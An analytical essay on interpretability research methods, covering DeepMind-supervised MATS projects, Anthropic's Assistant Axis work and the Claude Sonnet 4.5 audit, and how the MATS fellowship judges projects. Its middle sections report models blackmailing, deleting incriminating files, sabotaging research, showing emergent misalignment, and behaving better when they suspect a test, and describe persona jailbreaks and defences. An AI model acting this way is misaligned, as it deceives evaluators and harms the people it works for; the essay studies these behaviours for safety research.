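Google DeepMind's interpretability team illustrates its rules with three projects by MATS fellows it supervised. Two pairs explored until they noticed something odd, while a third chose a task at the start and kept looking for a method that could solve it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* presents all three accounts as stylised. Each project led to a paper co-authored by Nanda, so readers can compare the stylised account with the published one. Other groups have since retested the results or studied the same questions.

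### What a model learns when it learns to reason

Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin wanted to know how training a language model to reason changes it. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, and usually does much better at mathematics than the base model it was trained from.

The pair's first experiment used text that a reasoning model had written. At every token, they used KL divergence to measure how much the base model's next-token prediction differed from the reasoning model's. KL divergence is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities, and it grows as their predictions move apart. The experiment requires no training because it only involves running both models on the text.

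The two models agreed almost everywhere. The large differences were mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", in which the reasoning model abandons its approach and tries another. When the two researchers had the base model continue from "Wait", it backtracked fairly well. They hypothesised that the base model could already backtrack but was bad at telling when to.

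To test this, they built a hybrid. According to the supervisors, the base model writes the answer, the reasoning model occasionally signals when to backtrack, and a steering vector makes the base model backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

The published hybrid is more complicated. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used a very small sparse autoencoder to sort 430,122 sentences of reasoning into kinds, and found that 10 to 20 kinds described them reasonably well. For each kind, they trained a steering vector that makes the base model more likely to write such a sentence. They also trained one general vector on random samples of reasoning text to capture traits such as writing in the first person. As the base model writes, the reasoning model processes the same text, and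 a classifier uses the reasoning model's activations to pick the kind of sentence that should come next. The hybrid tries the matching vector at several strengths and keeps the token that is most probable under the reasoning model.

In the October 2025 version of the paper, the best result came from the base model Qwen2.5-32B guided by the reasoning model QwQ-32B. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the base model scored 63.4%, the hybrid 84.4% and the reasoning model 86.4%. The hybrid closed 91% of the gap while steering only 12% of the tokens. With reasoning models trained to imitate the answers of a larger model, DeepSeek's R1, it closed less of the gap, at 57% and 58% for the two largest and only 18% and 3.5% for the two smallest.

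The control experiments suggest that timing explains less of the gain than the paper's title implies. With the general vector alone, the base model scored 76.8%, which accounts for 13.4 of the 21 points gained. When the hybrid picked the kind of step at random, it scored 77.8%, so choosing the right step at the right moment added 6.6 points, slightly less than a third of the gain. Venhoff and colleagues reasonably regard these controls as support for their hypothesis, because the full method clearly beat random timing, but a general push towards reasoning-style text seems to have helped more. The reasoning model also contributed more than timing, since it chose among the candidate tokens.

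A year later, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, approached the same question without steering vectors. They generated text with a small base model, but used its reasoning counterpart's next token wherever the two models preferred different ones, which was at about 4% of positions. This raised accuracy on 120 hard competition problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the reasoning model.

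The anomaly evidently pointed to something real, because a few positions account for most of the difference in performance. Zhang and colleagues used fixed rules to insert words like "Wait" into the base model's answers, but this did not reproduce the benefit of the borrowed tokens. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the reasoning model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain by itself. This fits the large effect of the general vector, since both make the base model write more like a reasoning model from the start. The borrowed tokens don't show whether the base model lacked timing or skill, because a borrowed token may supply the content of a step as well as its timing.

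### Names a model does and doesn't know

Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were using sparse autoencoders to study hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as facts. They came across some components that became active on names the model had learned facts about, and others that became active on names it had not, such as "Michael Joordan" or a film called "20 Angry Men". They hypothesised that the model keeps track of which people and things it recognises.

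The published search was systematic. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two versions of Google's Gemma 2 for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They then gave every autoencoder component a score:

share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it.

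A component that responds to 90% of unknown films and 10% of known ones would score 0.8 for films. The pair reversed the subtraction to find components for known names. To avoid choosing a component that worked only for films, they picked the one whose lowest score across the four categories was highest. They also excluded components that were active on more than 2% of random text. They then tested the components on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The components for unknown names responded to these songs more often, as expected under their hypothesis.

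If the hypothesis is right and the model uses these components to decide whether to answer, strengthening them should also change its decision. Ferrando and colleagues tested this by asking the smaller chat model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" component made the model refuse almost every time, and also made it refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the "known" component could make the model invent facts about a player who does not exist, but it reduced refusals only slightly across the 100 questions. The supervisors' short history lists both effects but omits this difference in size. Both effects were also weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

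Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, reproduced the strong effect of the "unknown" component but questioned what it proves. Ferrando and colleagues had pushed the model's activity by about twice its normal size. When Che and Li instead set the component to values it takes on ordinary text, refusals barely changed. Copying its value from questions about unknown names into matching questions about known ones transferred only a small fraction of the usual difference in refusals. Their tests did find an effect for another direction, which controls whether a model refuses instructions, so the tests were not simply too weak.

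The component can therefore make the model refuse, but it is probably not the main reason the model normally does. One of the original results is harder to reconcile with this conclusion. Refusals fell sharply when Ferrando and colleagues edited the model so that none of its parts could write along the "unknown" direction, and this edit did not involve an oversized push. But it applied throughout the model and to every token, so it may have removed more than one component's signal.

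The supervisors now think the project mattered more as evidence that sparse autoencoders can uncover unexpected things than for what it showed about hallucination. Che and Li's audit barely weakens that claim, because they also found that the components distinguish known names from unknown ones, which the autoencoder had not been trained specifically to do.

### A task chosen before the method

Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted to control what a model learns during fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. The dataset can contain a misleading cue that developers can't realistically remove. For example, a very capable model might detect hints that it is in training and learn to behave well only when those hints are present.

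The pair turned this into a strict proxy task. Every training example would contain the unwanted cue, and they had to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. This ruled out the obvious solutions, such as deleting the bad examples or adding good ones.

They kept the same task throughout the project but changed the dataset. The supervisors describe several methods that failed, but no first experiment or surprise. One of the failed methods removed unwanted concepts from the gradients, the signals that determine how training adjusts the model. The pair finally succeeded by removing the concepts from the model's internal activity, a method called concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT).

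Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, explain that CAFT projects the model's activity away from the directions that represent the unwanted concept. For a single direction *d* of length 1, this means replacing the activity *h* with

*h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*.

The method removes the concept both when the model processes a training example and when the training algorithm calculates how to adjust the model. The model can't use the concept to predict the examples, so training is less likely to strengthen it. The developer stops removing the concept once training ends.

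The best-known test of CAFT concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns a narrow bad habit starts to misbehave much more widely. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may say in an unrelated conversation that AI should enslave humans. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report that CAFT reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models with 24 and 32 billion parameters. They see the preparation as its main drawback, because developers have to train sparse autoencoders for each model and people have to interpret the components.

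Schreiber and Goldstein studied a much simpler solution, stopping training earlier. They saved copies of 12 open models during training on insecure code and found that the models learned most of the task before the wider misbehaviour appeared. In five of the seven training runs that produced emergent misalignment, stopping early avoided it completely while the model kept at least 90% of what it had learned about the task. Early stopping leaves the data unchanged, so the rules of the pair's proxy task allow it. The supervisors do not mention it among the discarded methods. Schreiber and Goldstein still say that CAFT balances task performance and alignment better. Early stopping also depends on the model learning the task before the unwanted habit, so it would help little with a cue that the model picks up immediately.

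Riché and colleagues compared CAFT with other methods in nine settings. Each dataset taught a wanted trait, such as answering in French, together with an unwanted one, such as sycophancy. On average, CAFT did worse than the methods that best kept the wanted trait while suppressing the unwanted one, although the confidence intervals were wide. The comparison also included the group's own method, which came out ahead.

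Riché and colleagues' design shows a weakness of the insecure-code test. The model only has to learn one narrow skill and nothing broader, so a method can pass by preventing all broad learning. Developers usually want some lessons to generalise, so Riché and colleagues included wanted traits that should carry over to new situations. CAFT may therefore have done better on the original test than at the real goal of controlling which lessons a model generalises.

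### How far each signal could be trusted

Each pair had a different kind of reason to continue. Venhoff and Arcuschin had found an anomaly, Ferrando and Obeso had confirmed a causal prediction, and Casademunt and Juang had made progress on a task set in advance. The later studies suggest how each kind of evidence can mislead, and what a researcher could check before committing months of work.

| Signal | How it could appear even if the idea is wrong | Further check |
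|---|---|---|
| Anomaly: two models disagree mainly at a few words | The models may differ only in style | Put those words into the base model's answers and see whether it solves more problems |
| Causal prediction: steering changes how often a model refuses | A very large push may have effects that the component never has in normal use | Repeat the test with values that occur on ordinary text |
| Progress on a set task: training causes less misalignment | The method may prevent broad learning of every kind | Test whether a useful habit from the same data still carries over to new situations |

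An anomaly takes the least work to find and justifies the least further work. The disagreement at "Wait" justified another day on the question, but it did not show that the base model could backtrack. The pair's next experiment could have refuted that idea almost immediately, because the base model might have written nonsense after "Wait". They built the hybrid, which took far more work, only after this small test. Each result justified roughly the next step, as it should in staged commitment.

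Researchers can test a causal prediction with a steering vector within minutes, and the prediction can fail clearly. The result for the "unknown" component looked decisive because the model refused almost every time. But the size of the effect depended partly on the steering strength, which Ferrando and colleagues had chosen by trying different values on separate data. They could also have reported the effect at a normal strength. A weak result would not have justified abandoning the project, since the components were interesting anyway, but it would have led to a more modest claim about how the model decides to refuse.

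A fixed task makes failures easier to recognise. Casademunt and Juang could tell that removing concepts from the gradients was not good enough, because every method had to solve the same problem. The other two pairs had no such standard while they explored. Their supervisors say that the proxy task came after the insight, so these histories can't show that a proxy task helped either pair find its insight.

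The drawback of a fixed task is that it may give no encouragement for a long time. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the task is solvable at all, and that each method has a 30% chance of working if it is. The first method then has a 15% chance of success. After three failures, the probability that the task is solvable falls to

(0.5 × 0.7³) / (0.5 × 0.7³ + 0.5) ≈ 26%,

and the fourth method has only about an 8% chance. The pair might still be right to try it if a method takes three days to test, but probably not if it takes two months. Researchers with a fixed task could therefore use two limits, a short one for each method and a longer one for the task. If Casademunt and Juang had dropped their task along with the first method that failed, they would not have developed CAFT.

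### Missing dates and detours

The three histories don't include durations, but publication dates set some outer limits. Ferrando and Obeso used the Gemma Scope autoencoders, which Google DeepMind released on 31 July 2024, and their paper appeared that November. They therefore had three to four months to work with the autoencoders, or somewhat more if they had early access, which is possible because one of their co-authors had helped build them. The paper that introduced emergent misalignment is dated 24 February 2025 on the MATS research page. The CAFT paper followed in July, so Casademunt and Juang probably settled on emergent misalignment as a test within the last five months of their project.

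These dates don't show when each project first produced promising results. Venhoff and Arcuschin could have noticed the pattern at "Wait" after two days or two months. We therefore can't tell from the three projects whether two weeks is a good limit, even though the team uses them to illustrate an approach that includes one. Ferrando and Obeso published more than a year before the team set out its rules, so their success is at most an example of habits the team later turned into rules.

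The history of the reasoning project also leaves out a June 2025 paper, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, which described the behaviour of reasoning models that imitate DeepSeek's R1. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) read 100 chains of reasoning from R1 and 100 answers from GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, and noted that reasoning models more often backtrack, express uncertainty and test examples. They then made steering vectors that increased or reduced these behaviours.

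If the pair did this work before comparing the two models token by token, they already knew that backtracking mattered and how to steer it. They would have recognised the meaning of "Wait" much faster than a newcomer, and the hybrid would have been a natural next step. The publication dates alone can't establish this order. But the supervisors' version, in which a simple comparison leads directly to an insight, probably makes the discovery look easier to repeat than it was.

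The October paper also credits Venhoff with "many iterations of the hybrid model", whereas the history mentions a single experiment that worked. Iteration is normal in research, but if a team redesigns a hybrid until it does well, some of the success may come from the redesign. The result is then weaker evidence for the idea behind the hybrid than success on the first attempt would be. A record of the early versions and their scores would show how much the pair knew when they decided to continue.

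### Why three successes say little about checkpoints

The largest gap in this evidence is the lack of information about projects that the team dropped. The supervisors chose three that succeeded, and MATS's research page also highlights finished work. These sources show what successful projects looked like early on, but to use an early signal at a checkpoint, readers also need to know how often failed projects looked the same.

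The three histories don't show how often unsuccessful projects also had promising early results, which determines how well such results predict success. Suppose a programme runs 100 projects and ten lead to important papers. All ten showed a striking anomaly or a successful steering experiment in the first few weeks. If 45 of the other 90 did too, a project with such a signal has an 18% chance of success (10 in 55), not much better than the 10% chance of a project picked at random. If only five of the others did, the chance is 67% (10 in 15), and the signal is an excellent reason to commit.

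Many failed projects probably also start with a promising signal. Language models behave oddly in many ways, so someone who explores for two weeks will usually find an anomaly. Steering a model hard enough will often change its behaviour somehow. Progress on a difficult task fixed in advance is probably rarer among failed projects, because researchers can't choose the task to suit their findings. If so, it deserves more weight at a checkpoint than the other two signals, although it may take longer to appear.

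Nanda's MATS stream could provide some of the missing evidence, since each round produces about 16 sprint projects. If Nanda recorded which signal each pair had at the end of the sprint, and checked a year later which results had held up when retested, a few rounds would give a first estimate of how often each signal is a false alarm. The estimate would still leave out projects that everyone abandoned.

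## Open-ended exploration at Anthropic

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic explores much more freely than Google DeepMind's two-week rule allows. Lindsey, a former computational neuroscientist, leads what Anthropic calls its model psych team. According to MATS's *Jack Lindsey*, the team studies how language models represent personas, emotions and their own situation, and uses its methods to audit Anthropic's models for signs of deception. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* compares Lindsey's approach with the DeepMind team's and describes two of his projects. One began with a vague question and had no clear goal for a month or two. The other began with an experiment somebody tried just to see what would happen.

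Lindsey's team, which had five members in late 2025, picks an interesting question or strange behaviour and tries whatever might explain it. The researchers may steer the model, look at autoencoder components, or write the first words of an answer and let the model continue. Once they have an insight, they can often find an objective task to test it on. Lindsey finds such tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful before then, and he is wary of focusing on them too much. DeepMind's team also lets researchers ignore proxy tasks while they explore, so the two approaches differ mainly in how long that exploration can last.

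### What is the Assistant?

As a MATS fellow, Christina Lu led the first project, which was about the character people meet when they talk to a chatbot. A language model first learns to continue all kinds of text, which enables it to imitate many characters. Developers then train it to answer as a helpful assistant. In *assistant axis*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, the researchers admit that even the people who shape this character don't fully know what it is.

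After a month or two of trying different things, the team noticed a direction in the models' internal activity that seemed to represent the Assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes the finished method. The team told three open models to play 275 characters, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost. As each character, the models answered 240 questions under five instructions. To get a vector for each character, the team averaged a model's activity over the answers in which it played the part well enough. The team then looked for the directions along which these vectors varied most.

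In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters to roles such as evaluator and consultant. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme characters, the models' normal answers were 0.03 from the consultant end. On the other leading directions, they were at least 0.27 from the nearest end. For most experiments, the team used the Assistant Axis, a simpler direction that points much the same way. It is the average activity of the normal Assistant minus the average for the characters.

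The team could now run objective tests. One used 1,100 jailbreaks that tell a model to become someone harmful, such as a violent extremist. They worked 65–89% of the time, whereas the same questions without a jailbreak produced harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time. Steering towards the Assistant helped, but a constant push can damage a model's other abilities. The team therefore developed activation capping, which replaces the activity *h* with

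*h* − min(*h* · *v* − *τ*, 0) *v*.

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and *τ* is the lowest position allowed on it. If *τ* is 5, the formula moves a model at position 3 up by 2 and leaves a model at position 6 unchanged.

In two of the models, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% (roughly 50% in Anthropic's summary) without lowering performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. Given the original success rates, 26–35% of the jailbreaks would still succeed after a 60% reduction. The team chose the limit and the layers by comparing results on these same tests, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

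Lu and colleagues also found that models can leave the Assistant character without a jailbreak. They had other AI systems play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away when users described emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. Models that had drifted further from the Assistant along the axis were more likely to answer a harmful question next, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the axis does not measure harm itself, since angel and demon characters are about equally far from the Assistant and only the demon is especially dangerous.

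Other researchers have since extended this work and found a limit to the method. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports drift in long coding sessions across 23 leading models from ten organisations, although the amount of drift varied greatly. Lu had found little drift in short coding conversations. *Social Priors* (2026) used the published axis on models whose extra training had changed how they trust and cooperate. The training had also shifted the models along the axis, but capping did not reverse the change in behaviour. A shift along the axis can therefore accompany a change in behaviour without causing it.

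### What happens if Claude thinks the situation is real?

The second project was part of Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to DeepMind's team, somebody wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and the model then blackmailed people more often. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report for the model, describes a more deliberate process. The auditors focused on test awareness because the model mentioned tests more often as training went on, and because autoencoder components related to fake or fictional content became more active. Both accounts can be true, since researchers can try a casual experiment during a planned audit, but the system card suggests that the question had more evidence behind it than DeepMind's account implies.

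The main experiment used 100 invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. The auditors selected 14 vectors that might represent test awareness. Ten were autoencoder components, and four came from pairs of prompts, such as one that calls a scenario fictional and one that calls it real. The auditors then steered the model away from each vector in turn. This always made the model mention tests less often, but with most vectors the rate of misbehaviour stayed at 0% or rose to between 1% and 5%.

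The rise from 0% to roughly 8% is the largest effect among 14 vectors. Even if the auditors had picked that vector in advance, 8 cases in 100 would be compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 15%. The effect also depended heavily on the test.

| Test | How often the unsteered model mentioned being tested | Misbehaviour before steering | Highest rate after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
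| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Without any steering, an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the invented temptations and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios. Anthropic reasonably concluded that test awareness explained some, but not all, of the newer model's better behaviour.

Lindsey thinks targeting the blackmail rate would have been harmful. Researchers searching for the vector that caused the most blackmail could easily have found one that simply makes a model behave badly. They needed to aim at suppressing test awareness and measure misbehaviour independently. This aim alone gave too little guidance, because many vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without changing what it did, and the researchers had to keep experimenting to find out why. However, the auditors adjusted the steering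 strength to produce the largest observable effects that left the model coherent. If those effects included misbehaviour, the measurement was not fully independent.

### Other explanations for the misbehaviour

Any strong disturbance might make a model behave badly, so the auditors also steered with ten random autoencoder components. These reduced talk of tests somewhat but caused no misbehaviour. The auditors had scaled the random components to match the other components, but the vectors made from prompts varied in size. DeepMind's team reports that a vector from a single pair of prompts worked best, so the random controls may not have matched the most effective vector in strength.

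Later experiments disagree about how much this matters. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that steering a small Llama model between test and real use affected three tasks, and that random vectors of matching size reproduced none of the effects. But gentic.news reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the blackmail experiment on GLM-5, an open model, unrelated vectors, including one about where to place things on shelves, changed the blackmail rate as much as vectors about tests did. On that model, at least, a rise in blackmail would be weak evidence about test awareness.

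Anthropic could not rule out that the vectors also contained something about ethics, but considered this unlikely because the prompt pairs did not mention good or bad behaviour. Steering might also have damaged the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual even when a model misbehaves without steering. It may have stopped suspecting a test or stopped thinking carefully.

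The auditors found some evidence that did not depend on steering. They took 1,000 answers from an earlier version of the model and looked at those that did not mention tests. Four of the autoencoder components were slightly better than chance at predicting which of these answers were misaligned. This supports a small role for unspoken test awareness.

The experiment in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (Hua et al., 2026) is more convincing because it had a known answer. Hua and colleagues trained a model to add a particular kind of note to its code when it was being tested, so they knew how it should behave in real use. Steering made it behave that way during tests. They had made the steering vector from the original model, before this training, so the vector could not simply have encoded the new habit. This is a good proxy task for whether steering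 can suppress test awareness, but it doesn't show what Sonnet 4.5 would have done in real use.

Steering is not always the best way to suppress test awareness, and it does not always reveal worse behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) found that telling a specially trained model it was not in a test worked better than steering it with a vector. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing test awareness did not increase self-preservation in either of the two models tested this way.

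The exploratory experiment on Sonnet 4.5 led to a method that Anthropic has kept using in its audits, although researchers still disagree about how to interpret the experiment's results. Anthropic suppressed test awareness again when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In June, it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, but that this awareness had so far had only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

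### Who can afford looser limits?

DeepMind's team says Lindsey's group does not need strict time limits because it has good research taste and early access to new models. The group can also use private data, such as transcripts from the models' training. Few people have searched this data, so the group is more likely to find something by exploring it.

A short test that misses good ideas does more harm where good ideas are common. For example, two researchers with twelve weeks might use a two-week test that misses half of the good ideas. If only 20% of ideas are good, they do about equally well with or without the test. If 60% are good, committing to the first idea gives them a 60% chance of a good project, while testing up to two ideas gives them only 51%.

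Early access mattered for Sonnet 4.5, because nobody outside Anthropic could have steered the model before its release. It does not explain the persona project, because Lu and colleagues used models that anyone could download, none of which, they note, was among the most advanced. Lindsey (2026) says in *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey* that outsiders could do the same kind of work on open models, though he considers it a luxury to do it on Claude.

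The persona project also had tools that already worked and a supervisor who knew the subject. Lu's supervisor, Lindsey, had co-written a 2025 paper on finding directions for character traits, and Lu's team used similar methods. These are better reasons to give a project extra time than taste alone, because other people can check them beforehand. Taste is easy to recognise after a success, but beforehand almost anyone who wants to continue a project can believe they have it.

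### Would the two-week rule have ended the persona project?

The strict version of DeepMind's rule, which allows a single two-week extension, would have given Lu's team four weeks to validate an insight. The team spent a month or two without a clear goal before it found the Assistant direction, so the rule would probably have ended the project or nearly ended it. The looser version, which lets researchers continue if they still have ideas, would probably have let the project continue.

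The answer also depends on what the time limit applies to, since DeepMind's team allows another two weeks for each new approach to a problem. Lu's team tried many approaches to one question, so if each had its own limit, the project could have continued for two months without breaking the rule.

A focused project might have reached part of the result sooner. A team trying to resist jailbreaks based on characters could have started with a difference in means, which is how Lu's team eventually defined the Assistant Axis. In their experiments, this method worked as well as using the main direction from the map of characters. DeepMind's team suspects that the project might have failed to produce results if it had started with proxy tasks. This seems plausible for the map and for the discovery that ordinary conversations cause drift, but less so for the defence against jailbreaks.

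Once somebody thought of the experiment, the team could probably have run a first version in a day. The full version required about 330,000 answers from each model, but a first attempt with 30 characters and 20 questions would have needed only 600. The slow part of the two months was finding the right experiment, and nobody can say whether a deadline would have made the team think of it sooner or give up.

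One success shows that a long exploration without a goal can produce a useful result, but it provides very little evidence about how often this happens. Suppose such projects succeed either 10% or 50% of the time. A success in a randomly chosen project would be five times as likely under the higher rate. But DeepMind's team used the persona project as an example because it had gone well. If the team had ten projects to choose from, it would have found at least one success 65% of the time under the lower rate and almost always under the higher one, so the example would favour the higher rate by only about 1.5 to 1.

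This exploration was also limited in time. Lu did the work under the MATS and Anthropic fellowships, which each last a few months. A fellow who explores for two months of a twelve-week programme has only about three weeks left to design objective tests, run them and write the paper, so projects like this one usually need more time than the original fellowship provides.

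## The MATS fellowship's extension and the charge of shallow work

According to MATS, its main phase lasts 10 to 12 weeks, and fellows who show promise can then apply for a funded extension of another 6 to 12 months. This applies staged commitment to a whole programme, which planned for 120 fellows in the summer of 2026. Critics say the programme still produces mostly shallow research. They variously blame the short main phase, the job market or the mentors, and each explanation would call for a different change.

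### A written plan and a review

Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and submit a research plan about halfway through. Since the winter of 2023–24, MATS has also had research managers who check in with fellows every week and report to the mentors.

In that winter's cohort, fellows had to write plans explaining a danger from AI, how their work would reduce it, and what they would do. This made them think about the ultimate goal of their research, but not until about week five. Ten former fellows graded the plans, and the median score was 76 out of 100. MATS used the grades mainly as feedback, though they occasionally influenced extension decisions.

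The grades seem to predict very little. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compared them with mentors' ratings in three later cohorts. The rank correlations were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The correlations with later publications were all between −0.04 and 0.08. One possible reason is that the graders looked at whether a project would reduce risk, while mentors cared more about how well the fellow carried it out. MATS concluded that the plans were worth keeping because they make fellows think, but that the grades were a poor measure of fellows' performance.

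For the 2024 extension, MATS considered the mentor's endorsement, the research plan, and whether the fellow had found outside funding. The funders gave MATS a second opinion from people who did not work with the fellow. MATS now pays for the extension itself and, according to *Applying to MATS*, bases its decisions on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work in the main phase. If the reviewers' scores are as uninformative as the plan grades, the endorsement matters more. Mentors tend to be generous with it. In the winter of 2023–24, their average rating of how strongly they wanted a fellow to receive further support was 8.1 out of 10.

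### How selective is the extension?

Fifty of the 63 fellows in that cohort applied for the extension, and MATS accepted 36, or 72% of applicants. In recent cohorts it has accepted roughly 80% of applicants. Other published figures are for the share of all fellows who continued. That share was 57% in the early cohort, compared with about 75% in *Applying to MATS* and "over 80%" in *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*. The last figure and the 80% acceptance rate could both be true of one cohort only if nearly every fellow applied.

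Getting into MATS is much harder than getting an extension. About 2,200 people applied for the summer of 2026, and MATS made about 120 offers, or about one for every 18 applicants. MATS therefore selects most strictly before anyone has started a project, using applications that predict mentors' later ratings poorly. Nanda's separate process relies more on watching people do research.

The easier decision, whether to extend a fellowship, also involves more money. For the twelve-week main phase, MATS provides a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 for computing, as well as housing and food. The extension provides a monthly stipend of $7,680 and $8,000 a month for computing. A six-month extension comes to $94,080, more than twice the $43,200 in stipend and computing for the main phase, and a full year comes to more than four times that amount.

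A checkpoint that lets through 80% of projects can't remove many weak ones. Suppose that 60 out of 100 projects deserve more time and reviewers must extend 80. Even if they recognised every weak project, they would still extend 20 of them, only 12 fewer than the 32 they would extend on average by choosing at random.

MATS is strict at the start because it considers mentors' time scarcer than money. It said in 2024 that it would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one, and without MATS, 74% of that winter's mentors would have spent the time on the same projects they pursued outside the program. Mentors are usually less involved during the extension, so a weak project takes less of their time then. This explains why MATS is so selective about people, but it is a weak argument for extending four projects out of five.

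### What the extra months add

MATS studied the extension that ran from April to July 2024. Of the 36 fellows who took part, 16, most of them based in London, answered a survey at the end. About five months later, 18 gave further information in a survey and interviews. Fellows generally felt they had only begun to gain momentum in the ten-week main phase and were far from having publishable results. Many said the extension was often the only time they produced work that others could judge.

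About 75% of fellows published their research in some form, including blog posts and code. MATS reports that 57% had a peer-reviewed paper, but describes this once as a share of those who published and once as a share of everyone, so the figure for the whole group is either 43% or 57%. Fellows were evenly divided among those who fell short of, met and exceeded their original goals. Nobody left early, which is a good sign for morale but also means that no fellow quit during those four months after deciding that the research was not worth finishing.

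The survey is better evidence of how fellows experienced the programme than of what the extra time achieved. Only about half of the fellows answered, and people who have just received four more months to finish a project are likely to think they needed the extra time. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* counts publications by fellows who continued and by those who didn't.

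| Cohort | Published, main phase only | Published, with extension |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| Winter 2024–25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |

Fellows who continued were more likely to publish in every cohort. Some of the gap must be due to selection, because their mentors had endorsed them. But the fellows who did not continue include people who never applied. They were nearly half of that group in the first cohort in the table, and some may have taken jobs where they had little reason to publish. The summer 2025 figures are also incomplete, since MATS compiled them in May 2026, when some extensions were probably still running.

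The extension is now a large part of the fellowship. If three-quarters of fellows stay for another 26 weeks, the average fellow spends 12 weeks in the main phase and 19.5 in the extension, which is 62% of the total. *Applying to MATS* estimates about 60%. Judging MATS by what fellows have done after twelve weeks therefore leaves out more than half of the work.

### The poster session

In late 2025, a MATS mentor described the latest poster session in the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) by Ryan Kidd, a co-executive director of MATS. A large majority of the projects seemed to the mentor to have favoured fairly "shallow" investigations. The mentor agreed that deep scientific work is hard to complete in three months, but on a quick look saw few projects even heading in that direction. One exception was a fellow whose work the mentor considered deep and rigorous, though based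 on mistaken assumptions.

The mentor contrasted this with a 2017 internship under Owain Evans, spent sitting around and thinking about AI safety for three months. It led to some blog posts but nothing an employer could easily evaluate. The mentor believes it encouraged deeper thinking about the subject later, but admits it is hard to say how much credit it deserves.

Fellows contribute posters at the end of the main phase, as all 87 did in March 2026 (MATS, 2026). A project that continues for another six months is only about a third of the way through by then. This is a good answer to the complaint that results look thin, but it doesn't address the complaint about direction, because an extension usually gives fellows more time on the same question.

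The criticism is also based on one person's quick impression, with no definition of "shallow". Christina Lu's exploration of AI assistants was a MATS project, so the programme has room for at least some open-ended work. In a fairer test, several researchers would read a random sample of project summaries without knowing their source and rate how much each project would explain if it succeeded.

In the same discussion, Kidd also answered a related complaint from someone who hires for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the campus where MATS once held its programme. The critic thought that the typical fellow had become worse and that half of fellows could not explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd disagreed, saying that fellows' technical ability had consistently risen, and cited mentors' ratings, coding scores and the jobs fellows went on to. He agreed that fellows probably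 spent more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy than three years earlier, but he thought this was good. He added that most of the technical mentors the critic admired look mainly for research ability and believe that people can learn strategy and research taste on the job.

MATS's own analysis from May 2026 only partly supports Kidd's claim about ratings. Mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in the four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2026. Ratings may have risen before that, and mentors may use the scale differently. Someone who attended both an early cohort and the summer 2025 one guessed that quality had fallen slightly, although the early cohort also had more very incompetent people.

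None of this shows whether the work is deep, since a technically excellent fellow can still work on a shallow question. The Lightcone commenter was open to a separate programme devoted to understanding intelligence, and another reader replied that the PIBBSS fellowship already sounded like one. If such programmes have enough places, MATS can reasonably concentrate on experiments. But one would-be applicant with no technical background reported great difficulty finding any MATS mentor who would let a fellow spend the time thinking and writing until a thesis emerged.

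### Is the programme too short?

The length of the main phase limits what fellows can finish. In the winter of 2023–24, far fewer mentors than expected said the programme had advanced their own research agenda. MATS thought first-time mentors had hoped for more progress than ten weeks allowed.

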